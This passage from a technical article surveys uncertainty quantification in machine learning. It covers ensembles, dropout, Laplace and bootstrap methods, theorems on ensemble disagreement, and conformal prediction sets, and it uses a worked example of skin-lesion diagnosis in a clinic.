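**Deep ensembles.** The developer trains several copies of one network on the same records. Each copy starts from different random weights and gets the records in a different order, so the copies usually end up with different final weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Salamon, who showed in 1990 that committees of neural networks outperform their individual members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adapted it to modern networks in 2017. The drawback is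 that the developer has to train, store and run every copy.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times. If 20 passes gave patient B melanoma probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5, their average would be the prediction and their spread would measure the uncertainty. This needs only one trained network, but *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that it does not apply directly to models pretrained without dropout.

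The **Laplace approximation** replaces the posterior over a trained network's weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from those values. Weights that the data determine closely therefore get a narrow spread. With a flat prior, the border weight in the melanoma score built from 50 records would get a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation equal to its standard error, 0.32.

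The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights, so researchers simplify it. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) applied the method only to the last layer for CIFAR-10 and kept only the matrix's diagonal for ImageNet, for lack of computing power. The approximation also ignores very different weights that might fit the data equally well.

In the **bootstrap**, the developer draws a new data set of the same size from the original records, with replacement, and trains a model on it. Some records appear several times and about 37% do not appear. Repeating this many times shows how much the prediction would vary if the clinic had seen different patients. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prefer to give every record a random weight, so that each network still trains on all the data.

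| Method | Training | Cost of one prediction | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One full run per member, often 5 to 10 | One pass per member | Training data and freedom to retrain |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | Often 20 passes or more | Weights of a network trained with dropout |
| Laplace approximation | One run, plus the second derivatives | One pass, plus sampling of weights | Weights and, usually, training data |
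| Bootstrap | One full run per resampled data set | One pass per model | Training data and freedom to retrain |

A doctor who sees only a commercial model's outputs can't use any of these methods. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly gives several answers, but they all come from the same weights, so they don't show whether different models would disagree.

### Learning the spread in a single pass

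Evidential learning trains one network to output a distribution over predictive distributions, which avoids running several models. For three diagnoses, the network returns three positive numbers. Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities, and the total indicates how much evidence supports them. Outputs of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 give patient B's probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with a total of 10. Outputs of 400, 350 and 250 give the same probabilities, but their total of 1,000 indicates much less epistemic uncertainty.

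Training records contain diagnoses but not correct totals. If the developer applies log loss to the averaged probabilities, both sets of outputs get the same penalty for every possible diagnosis, so the loss does not favour the correct total. If the developer instead averages the log loss over the spread, a larger total always lowers the loss, however little data there is. Developers often add a penalty to prevent this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength. Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss in this way does not favour faithful estimates of uncertainty about the probabilities.

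### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), is the best-known early comparison. They trained image classifiers on pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on the same kinds of pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so the researchers could measure whether confidence fell as much as accuracy did. They set the temperatures for temperature scaling using undistorted pictures, as a developer would before putting a model into use.

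The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted test sets. A quarter of the sets had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
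| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, but ensembles got worse more slowly. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the advantage was not just due to the ensemble's greater size. An ensemble with five members gave most of the benefit. Ensembles also did best on news posts and on bacterial DNA from unfamiliar classes.

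The results were less clear for 37 million records of online advertisements, the data most like a table of patient measurements. Ensembles had the best Brier scores at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them when the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries. Temperature scaling did worse than no correction. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference, another Bayesian approximation, did best under heavy shift, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

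### Where the comparison stands now

Ensembles remain strong, but recent benchmarks suggest that the best method depends on the task. *probly* reports experiments with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could decline to classify the most uncertain pictures, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with methods that need more computation. Deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting pictures very unlike the training data. Evidential methods were among the worst at detecting such pictures, and they also did worse than the ordinary network when the networks could decline pictures.

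*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods against a more direct target, the regret, which is how much larger a model's expected loss is than that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, so a good epistemic score should be high where the regret is high. Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which the paper approximated using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 pictures.

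| Method | Accuracy | Detecting similar but unfamiliar pictures (AUROC) | Ordering pictures by regret (0 = perfect, 1 = random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 95.9% | 0.902 | 0.478 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 94.8% | 0.872 | 0.476 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% of units off | 94.9% | 0.834 | 0.540 |
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.861 | 0.153 |

Deep ensembles came first of the 14 methods on accuracy and on detecting unfamiliar pictures, but eighth on ordering pictures by regret. The evidential network came first on regret in the table, where the score adjusts for the size of each model's regret. Without that adjustment it came last, because it ranked its own errors well but made larger ones than the other models.

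The methods' rankings for detecting unfamiliar pictures and for ordering by regret had a correlation of only 0.18. Across five data sets with fine-tuned pretrained networks and stable rankings, the median correlation was 0.21. A developer who picks a method because it detects unfamiliar pictures therefore has little assurance that it will find the patients for whom the model's probabilities are furthest from the truth.

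### Large pretrained models

Training five large models from scratch is usually too expensive, so researchers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model or add small networks on top of it. The resulting models share most of what they have learned, so they tend to disagree less. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

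*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that disagreement rose only slightly among three models that use fixed pretrained features to predict what happens next in a simulation. It rose by a factor of 1.13 when the researchers changed how things looked, and by 1.24 to 1.28 when they substituted a different history. The three models had received only about 5% of the training steps of the published model, so the result may not carry over to fully trained ones.

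Kirsch hypothesizes that disagreement may shrink in larger models because a wide network averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. If individual networks' probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 0.30, the averages of separate five-member ensembles have a standard deviation of only 0.13, and those of 64-member ensembles 0.04. An analyst who treated each 64-member ensemble as one model would conclude that there was almost no epistemic uncertainty, although the individual networks disagree as much as before.

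In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information but about the same accuracy, and they were slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. Ranking inputs by mutual information can therefore remain useful even when the values shrink, but a threshold chosen for a small network may be much too high for a large one.

### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

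Young uses two theorems about opposite situations to argue that ensemble disagreement depends on how developers train the networks and not on how much there is to learn.

The first, the collapse theorem, concerns networks trained on many related problems. In a noisier version of the earlier hospital example, the mark is malignant in either 90% or 10% of the children who have it, and the two rates are equally likely. A developer simulates many hospitals of both kinds and trains networks to predict a child's diagnosis from a hospital's adult records. Developers pretrain some tabular foundation models on simulated problems in this way.

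Since the adult records don't help, the prediction with the lowest log loss is 0.5. The better each network learns, the closer its prediction gets to 0.5, so the disagreement between networks falls toward zero. But someone who knew which kind of hospital it was would predict 0.9 or 0.1, so the true mutual information is still 0.37 nats. In an ensemble that represented the two possibilities properly, half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1.

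Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, repeating the experiment ten times. As the amount of training rose from 10 to 30,000, the ensembles' average mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early figure of 0.231 was no more informative than the later one, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

The collapse changes the split between the two kinds of uncertainty but not the total entropy, so a doctor would still see that the diagnosis is very uncertain. The collapse does harm if the developer takes the zero disagreement as proof that the uncertainty is aleatoric and decides not to collect records of children.

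The second result, the inflation theorem, applies to a linear model with more weights than training records. Suppose the nurse also scores how much each lesion itches, but every patient in the training data has a score of zero. The itching weight then has no effect on any training prediction, so training never changes it from its random starting value. For a new patient with an itching score of 3, the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions will be three times that of the starting values. With the same training data, the predictions will have a standard deviation of 0.3 if the developer draws the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3 if the developer uses 1.

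In general, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is

α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and P x is the part of the input that lies in directions the training data don't cover. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be as large or as small as the developer's choice of α makes it. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights on 20 records each. The measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and equalled the true variance only where α happened to equal τ.

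Disagreement is still meaningful under this formula. P x is larger for inputs that differ from the training data in new directions, so the ensemble ranks these inputs correctly even when α is wrong. In this linear case, α affects only the scale. Young also accepts that practical ensembles fall somewhere between the two situations, because developers stop training early and tune the ensemble's settings.

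### Are ensembles useful anyway?

Jain and Bates give the most developed defence of ensembles. They prove that, as the data set grows, a bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the Bayesian value. They divide the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble uses the same data for every member, so it can capture only the second part. This part was the larger one in four experiments, and the ensemble's scores ranked test cases in nearly the same order as the bootstrap estimate did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

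The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated from their average ratios, of how much of the whole bootstrap estimate the ensemble captured.

| Data | Resampling part ÷ training part | Ensemble estimate ÷ training part | Share of total captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

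The skin-lesion data had only 900 training images, and the ensemble missed about half of the estimated uncertainty. Uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the data matters most in small data sets, so a clinic with few records has a good reason to use the bootstrap despite the computation it requires.

These results don't refute Young. The proof assumes that the data can eventually determine the model's parameters, which is false for the hospital with no records of children. It also covers only estimates that depend on the data alone, so it does not show that variation from random starting weights measures ignorance. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. If so, much of what the score measures is training noise that averaging can remove, which is close to Young's point.

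A simpler defence of disagreement is that it measures how much averaging the models' predictions helps, whether or not it also measures ignorance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of climate forecasts, uses the fact that the variance of an ensemble's probabilities equals the improvement of the averaged prediction's Brier score over the models' mean score. For example, the two models that give patient B melanoma probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05 have an averaged prediction of 0.35. If patient B has melanoma, the models' Brier penalties are 0.1225 and 0.9025, with a mean of 0.5125, while the averaged prediction's penalty is 0.4225. If patient B does not have melanoma, the mean penalty is 0.2125 and the averaged prediction's penalty is 0.1225. In both cases the improvement is 0.09, which is the variance of the two probabilities.

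This guarantee is about how the averaged prediction compares with a typical member's, and it holds whatever caused the members to disagree. Together with Ovadia and colleagues' results, it is a good reason to use ensembles when the extra computation is acceptable. It does not show that 0.09 is the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove.

### Calibrating the spread

If an ensemble's spread depends partly on arbitrary training settings, a developer can try to correct the spread using confirmed diagnoses. Ordinary temperature scaling can't do this well because, when applied to the averaged prediction, it adjusts a 0.35 on which all members agree in the same way as a 0.35 that averages 0.65 and 0.05.

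Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers instead of one. If fₘ is the list of raw scores from member m and f̄ is the average of these lists, the calibrated prediction is

p = (1/M) Σ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ] / c₁ )

The first number, c₁, is a temperature that makes every member more or less confident. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's prediction and the average. The developer tries many pairs and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on held-out cases. The method needs only the members' probabilities, so it works on ensembles of black-box models.

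For patient B's two models, the raw scores for melanoma (the log-odds) are 0.62 and −2.94. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, they become 2.40 and −4.73, or probabilities of 0.92 and 0.01. The average probability rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If both models had given a probability of 0.35, stretching would have changed nothing, so c₂ mainly affects patients about whom the models disagree.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, using full and reduced versions of six text-classification tasks. It lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the data sets, five models with JUCAL outperformed 50 models with temperature scaling and needed about a tenth of the computation to run. Calibration took a few minutes on CPUs, whereas fine-tuning the models took 3,800 GPU hours. These ensembles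 combined models selected for their joint performance, so the gains may differ for ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting weights. The models are also much smaller than today's leading language models.

JUCAL could plausibly fix the problem in the inflation theorem. Heiss and colleagues note that developers usually choose the learning rate, initialisation and similar settings without considering their effect on the ensemble's spread. If that spread is wrong by a constant factor, c₂ can correct it, provided the held-out cases include some on which the members disagree for the same reason.

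Multiplying the distance between the networks' predictions by c₂ can't repair a collapse. If every network gives a child with the mark a probability of 0.5, that distance is zero and stays zero for any c₂. A developer can check for collapse by leaving a known group, such as patients under 40, out of the training data and seeing whether the ensemble disagrees more about them. If it doesn't, low disagreement about other unfamiliar patients is no evidence that the model has enough data on them.

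## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Recalibrating a model or an ensemble usually improves its probabilities but gives no guarantee about new patients. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by turning any model's scores into prediction sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen average rate, even if the scores are poor. The share of sets that contain the true outcome is called coverage.

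### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction, the version most people use, needs only a fixed model's scores and some labelled cases that played no part in training. It therefore works on a black-box model that outputs its probabilities. Suppose a clinic has 99 such patients, known as the calibration set, and accepts an error rate of 10%. The clinic then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on each calibration patient and note the probability of the confirmed diagnosis.
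2. Subtract that probability from one. The result is the patient's nonconformity score, which is high when the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In this invented example, it is 0.72.
4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those that score 0.72 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

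| | Mole | Melanoma | Psoriasis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | {mole} |
| Patient B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | {mole, melanoma} |

Adding up patient B's probabilities until they reached 90% gave a set of all three diagnoses, but that method assumed the probabilities were accurate. Conformal prediction instead uses confirmed diagnoses to set the threshold.

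With n calibration patients and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90. With eight patients, the rank would be nine, more than the number of scores, so the method has to keep every diagnosis.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next.

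1. Add the new patient's score for the true diagnosis to the 99 calibration scores. Nobody knows this score yet, but it has a definite value.
2. The model was fixed before anyone saw these 100 patients, so their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller. The new score is then below the threshold, and the set contains the true diagnosis.
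4. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller. The new score is then above the threshold, and the set misses the true diagnosis.

The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100, and ties can only raise it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not achieve its guarantee by being needlessly cautious. The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, but like recalibration, the method requires patients from outside the training data.

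The same procedure can be described as a series of hypothesis tests. Each diagnosis gets a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as high as its own, counting the new patient's:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Psoriasis scores 0.75 for patient B. If seven calibration scores are at least that high, its p-value is 0.08, which is below the 10% error rate, so the method drops it. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) matches coverage to the type I error of such a test (rejecting the true diagnosis) and set size to the type II error (keeping a false one). The coverage guarantee limits only the type I error.

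### Making set size follow difficulty

If the model's probabilities are the true ones, keeping every diagnosis above a fixed probability gives the smallest average sets for a given coverage. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, derive this kind of rule from a penalty of 1 for each diagnosis in the set and 1/λ for missing the true one. With λ = 0.28, the penalty for a miss is about 3.57. Including melanoma in patient B's set adds a penalty of 1 but lowers the expected penalty for a miss by 0.35 × 3.57 = 1.25, so it is worth including. Psoriasis is left out because including it would also add 1 but lower the expected penalty for a miss by only 0.89.

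This rule can work poorly for the hardest cases. With three possible diagnoses, the top probability is always at least 0.33, so a cutoff of 0.28 gives every patient at least one diagnosis. But a model that covers 419 skin conditions might assign a probability below 0.28 to every one of them for a very ambiguous rash. That patient would get an empty set, although a long list would better reflect the uncertainty.

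Adaptive prediction sets instead score each diagnosis by adding its probability to those of all the more likely diagnoses. Patient B's scores are 0.40 for mole, 0.75 for melanoma and 1.00 for psoriasis, and patient A's are 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. If calibration gave a threshold of 0.97, A's set would be {mole} and B's would be {mole, melanoma}. For a patient with ten possible conditions, each with a probability close to 0.1, the set would contain nine of them.

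If the threshold were 0.90, however, patient A would get an empty set, because mole alone scores 0.96. Zhang and Bates describe a version that multiplies the diagnosis's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1, so A's set would include mole about 94% of the time. A doctor might reasonably object to a set that depends on a random number. A clinic can instead add the top diagnosis to any empty set without lowering coverage.

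Numerical outcomes raise the same problem. Suppose another model predicts the depth of a melanoma in millimetres. The simplest score is the absolute error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 calibration patients is 0.8 mm, the interval for every new patient is the prediction plus or minus 0.8 mm. This interval is probably too wide for shallow melanomas and too narrow for deep ones.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts with a model that predicts two percentiles of the outcome, such as the 5th and the 95th. For the 95th percentile, the training penalty is 0.95 for each millimetre by which the true depth exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each millimetre by which it falls short. The total penalty is lowest when about 5% of depths exceed the prediction. The range between the two predicted percentiles can vary in width, but its coverage is not guaranteed.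 Romano and colleagues found that ranges from neural networks could cover far fewer outcomes than intended.

The conformal step corrects the ranges. Each calibration patient's score is

max(lower end − true depth, true depth − upper end)

The score is positive if the true depth lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. The clinic takes the 90th smallest score and moves both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. If that score is 0.1 mm, a range of 0.5 to 0.9 becomes 0.4 to 1.0, and a range of 1.5 to 4.0 becomes 1.4 to 4.1. If it is negative, the ranges shrink. The same rank argument applies.

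On simulated data whose spread varied with the input, fixed-width intervals were 2.91 long, while the corrected percentile ranges averaged 1.99. Both covered about 91% of outcomes. The misses could still fall mostly on one side, for example on melanomas deeper than the upper end of the range. Romano and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version with a separate threshold for each end, which limits misses above and below the range separately.

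### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over new patients and possible calibration samples, so it does not mean that patient B has a 90% chance of having a mole or melanoma. The model estimates that chance at 75%, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Hullman and colleagues criticise applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, and compare the mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals.

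Coverage can differ predictably with the size of the set. A set of all three diagnoses always contains the true one, provided the patient has one of the three. If a fifth of patients get such sets and overall coverage is 90%, coverage among the other patients is only (90 − 20) / 80, or 87.5%.

The calibration sample also matters. A clinic calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, so its long-run coverage depends on which 99 patients it happened to have. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent patients and scores without ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1 − α and a variance of

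α(1 − α) / (n + 2)

when (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. For 99 patients the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and there is about a 6% chance that long-run coverage is below 85%. With 999 patients the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A clinic that wants more assurance can aim for slightly more than 90%.

A doctor would prefer a 90% guarantee for every possible set of measurements. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the features are continuous, no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the data. Suppose a new patient's lesion is exactly 9.137 mm wide. No calibration patient has exactly that width, so everyone with these measurements could have psoriasis as far as the records show. To guarantee 90% coverage in that case, a method would have to include psoriasis at least 90% of the time. The same is true of mole and melanoma. Since the records would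 look the same whichever diagnosis was true, the method would have to include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time for every patient.

Such a method is no more informative than one that ignores the measurements and lists every diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10%. For numerical outcomes, the intervals would have infinite average length. The theorem does not rule out useful methods that make assumptions. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026), for example, calibrates on the patients most similar to the new one and derives a bound on coverage at that patient's measurements, under conditions on how outcomes behave near those measurements.

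### Coverage within groups

A more practical aim is 90% coverage in each of a few groups. The ordinary method does not ensure this, as an invented test on 100 patients shows:

| Group | Patients | Sets containing the true diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| 40 or under | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Younger patients' sets miss the true diagnosis six times as often, but overall coverage is exactly on target. More calibration patients would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the single threshold more precise. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives examples in which a straight line is fitted to data from a curve, or to data with uneven noise, and coverage at particular inputs stays well off target even with unlimited data.

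The simplest solution is to calculate a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration patients. The rank argument then holds within each group. If the threshold for younger patients rose to 0.85, their prediction sets would include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The set for Patient B, who is 35, would include all three diagnoses. The threshold for older patients would fall, and their sets would shrink.

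Calibrating each group separately takes more data. If younger patients make up a fifth of all patients, the clinic needs about 495 patients to have 99 younger ones. At a 10% error rate, prediction sets for any group with fewer than nine calibration patients include every possible diagnosis. Dividing patients finely soon becomes impractical. With 20 diameters in whole millimetres, 11 border scores and 80 ages, there are 17,600 combinations, and the clinic would need at least 158,400 patients to have nine for each.

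Groups can also be based on the diagnosis. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have melanoma, and the sets miss the correct diagnosis for six of them and for four of the other 90 patients. Overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for melanoma is 40%. To prevent this, the clinic compares melanoma's score for a new patient only with the scores of calibration patients who had melanoma, and does the same for the other diagnoses. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this needs roughly 1/α cases of each diagnosis. A diagnosis with fewer cases appears in every set, which would happen to many rare conditions in a list of 419.

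A clinic can also aim for higher overall coverage, which protects groups it has not identified. If the sets miss 2% of all true diagnoses, they can't miss more than 10% in any group that makes up at least a fifth of patients, even if all the misses fall in that group. But higher coverage makes the sets larger for everyone, including patients for whom the model was already reliable.

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) divides methods for making coverage more even into those that change the score, as adaptive prediction sets do, and those that give more weight to calibration cases similar to the new case. Another problem is choosing the groups across which coverage should be even. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that a method could reach 90% coverage by covering only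 the easy cases. Its method aims for even coverage across levels of the model's confidence and of a "trust score", which estimates how far a prediction is from the best possible classifier's. This targets cases where the model is overconfident, which grouping by age might miss.

### When new patients differ from past ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a general practice uses the clinic's model and threshold, and 80% of its patients are 40 or under. If coverage within each age group stays the same, overall coverage falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, and the practice could not detect the drop from the prediction sets alone.

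Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of patients. Each calibration patient's weight is the share of such patients in the new setting divided by their share in the old one. Older patients get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and younger ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is the smallest score at which calibration patients with that score or lower have at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight.

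The weighting makes the sample less informative. If 20 of the 99 calibration patients are young and carry 80% of the calibration weight, a standard formula gives the whole sample an effective size of about 31 equally weighted patients. The clinic also has to know the weights or estimate them well, and the relation between measurements and diagnoses must be the same at the clinic as where the calibration data were collected. If the model has no label for eczema, weighting cannot add eczema to a prediction set.

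When the change is gradual and nobody can calculate such ratios, a clinic might give recent patients more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) analyses weights fixed in advance. It shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum with one term for each past case. Each term measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if that case and the new one swapped places. Old cases should therefore count for less if they differ more from the new case, but the size of the loss is usually unknown.

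Online methods instead adjust the threshold after each confirmed diagnosis. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, use an update of this kind. In its simplest form, with a single threshold q and a step size η, it is

new q = old q + η × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold from 0.72 to 0.765, making later sets larger. A success lowers it to 0.715. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so the threshold is stable only when the error rate is 10%.

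A short calculation shows why this works for any sequence of patients. Adding up the updates over T patients gives

average error rate − α = (final q − first q) / (ηT)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so q can't move far outside that range. After 1,000 patients, the right side is between −0.0145 and 0.0065, so the error rate must be between 8.55% and 10.65%. These limits hold even if the mix of patients changes every week.

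The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. A method that gave nine patients in ten a set containing every possible diagnosis and the tenth an empty set would also meet it, so the clinic still has to check the size of the sets and the coverage in each group. The update also needs the true diagnosis soon after each prediction, but this may never be known for patients whom a doctor sends home without a biopsy.

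Noorani and colleagues use two thresholds because their method starts from a human expert's list of plausible diagnoses. One threshold decides which of the expert's diagnoses to keep, and the other decides which to add. The expert may propose different lists after learning where the model is strong. This would be a distribution shift, which is a good reason to use an online method even if the patients don't change.

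### From support vectors to split samples

The idea goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), which used support vector machines. These models separate two classes with a boundary that depends on only a few of the training points, called support vectors. The method adds a new point to the data with each possible label in turn and refits the boundary. For example, the new point might become a support vector under one label, when only 40 of the 801 points are support vectors. An exchangeable point would have about a 5% chance of being one of those 40, so the method can reject that label with 95% confidence.

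They tested this on handwritten 2s and 7s, with 800 images for training and 100 for testing. The new method made five errors, while an ordinary support vector machine made one. They therefore suggested keeping the support vector machine's predictions and using the new method only to attach a confidence to each. Conformal prediction is still used this way, as an addition to an existing model.

The general form, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every new case and every possible label. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, but with three possible diagnoses, it would have to train the model three times for each patient. The split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, trains the model only once, which made the method practical for large models. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book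 on the subject in 2005. Methods for uneven noise, adaptive sets and distribution shift mostly date from 2019 onwards. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 examines how prediction sets relate to other measures of uncertainty.

### What the size of a set measures

Doctors can safely read a larger set as a sign of greater uncertainty only if the scores are informative. Suppose a faulty model gives every diagnosis a random score. Each diagnosis then has a 90% chance of passing the threshold, so coverage is 90% and the average set contains 2.7 of the three diagnoses. Some patients would get one diagnosis and others three, purely by chance. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) similarly points out that without a guarantee about size, users can't tell whether a large set reflects real uncertainty or an inefficient method.

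Small sets can also mislead. If the model confidently classifies a melanoma as benign, the prediction set is {mole}. This is one of the 10% of cases where the guarantee allows the set to omit the correct diagnosis.

Comparing average set sizes between studies is also unreliable, since a better model gives smaller sets whatever conformal method is used. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) suggests measuring set size with the allowed error rate set to half the model's own error rate, instead of a fixed level. For its ImageNet classifier, which was 76.15% accurate, the allowed error rate would be about 12%.

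Set size is also a coarse measure. A patient with probabilities of 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02 gets the same set as patient A, {mole}, although melanoma missed the cutoff by only 0.01. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, recommend using the p-values of all the labels. These can be summarized simply by the second-largest p-value, which is high when another diagnosis is nearly as plausible as the top one. In their classification experiments, such summaries often ranked cases better than set size did for deciding when a model should abstain and for detecting distribution shift. Whether they beat the model's own probabilities depended on the task and the score.

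If even the largest p-value is low, the patient may be unlike anyone in the calibration set. With other scores, an empty prediction set can indicate this, but the basic score with a cutoff of 0.28 always leaves at least one of the three diagnoses in the set.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of uncertainty the sets reflect. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) expects set size to capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from a single model's softmax values. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, are also concerned about relying on a single model, so they build prediction sets from a collection of plausible distributions. Chau and colleagues interpret their scores as total uncertainty, including the effects of imperfect training and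 limited calibration data. This seems the safer interpretation because a poorly trained model can give large sets even when the outcome is predictable. But large sets alone do not show whether more data would help.

Retraining can provide some of the missing information. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, measure how much a label's probability rises when the model learns from the new case with that label attached. A large rise means that little existing data held the prediction in place. For exact Bayesian learning, they prove that

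variance of the label's probability = average probability × rise

For patient B's two equally plausible models, adding an identical patient with melanoma raised the average probability by 0.257, from 0.35 to 0.607. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.257 gives 0.09, the variance of the two models' probabilities. The result also explains why full conformal sets can be larger than split ones when data are scarce. Retraining on a wrong label can raise the probability the model gives that label enough for it to enter the set. For real networks the equation is only approximate, and measuring the rise requires retraining.

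The fall in average set size after adding a feature, such as whether a lesion has recently changed, can also indicate how useful that feature is. Zhang and Bates prove that this fall lies between two measures of the information gained, allowing for error terms for calibration and for the model. The model's error terms grow as its probabilities move away from the true ones, so a poor model can make a useful feature look worthless. Even with a good model, set size and mutual information can rank features differently, because mutual information averages over all possible probability cutoffs, whereas set size depends mainly on cutoffs near the calibrated threshold.

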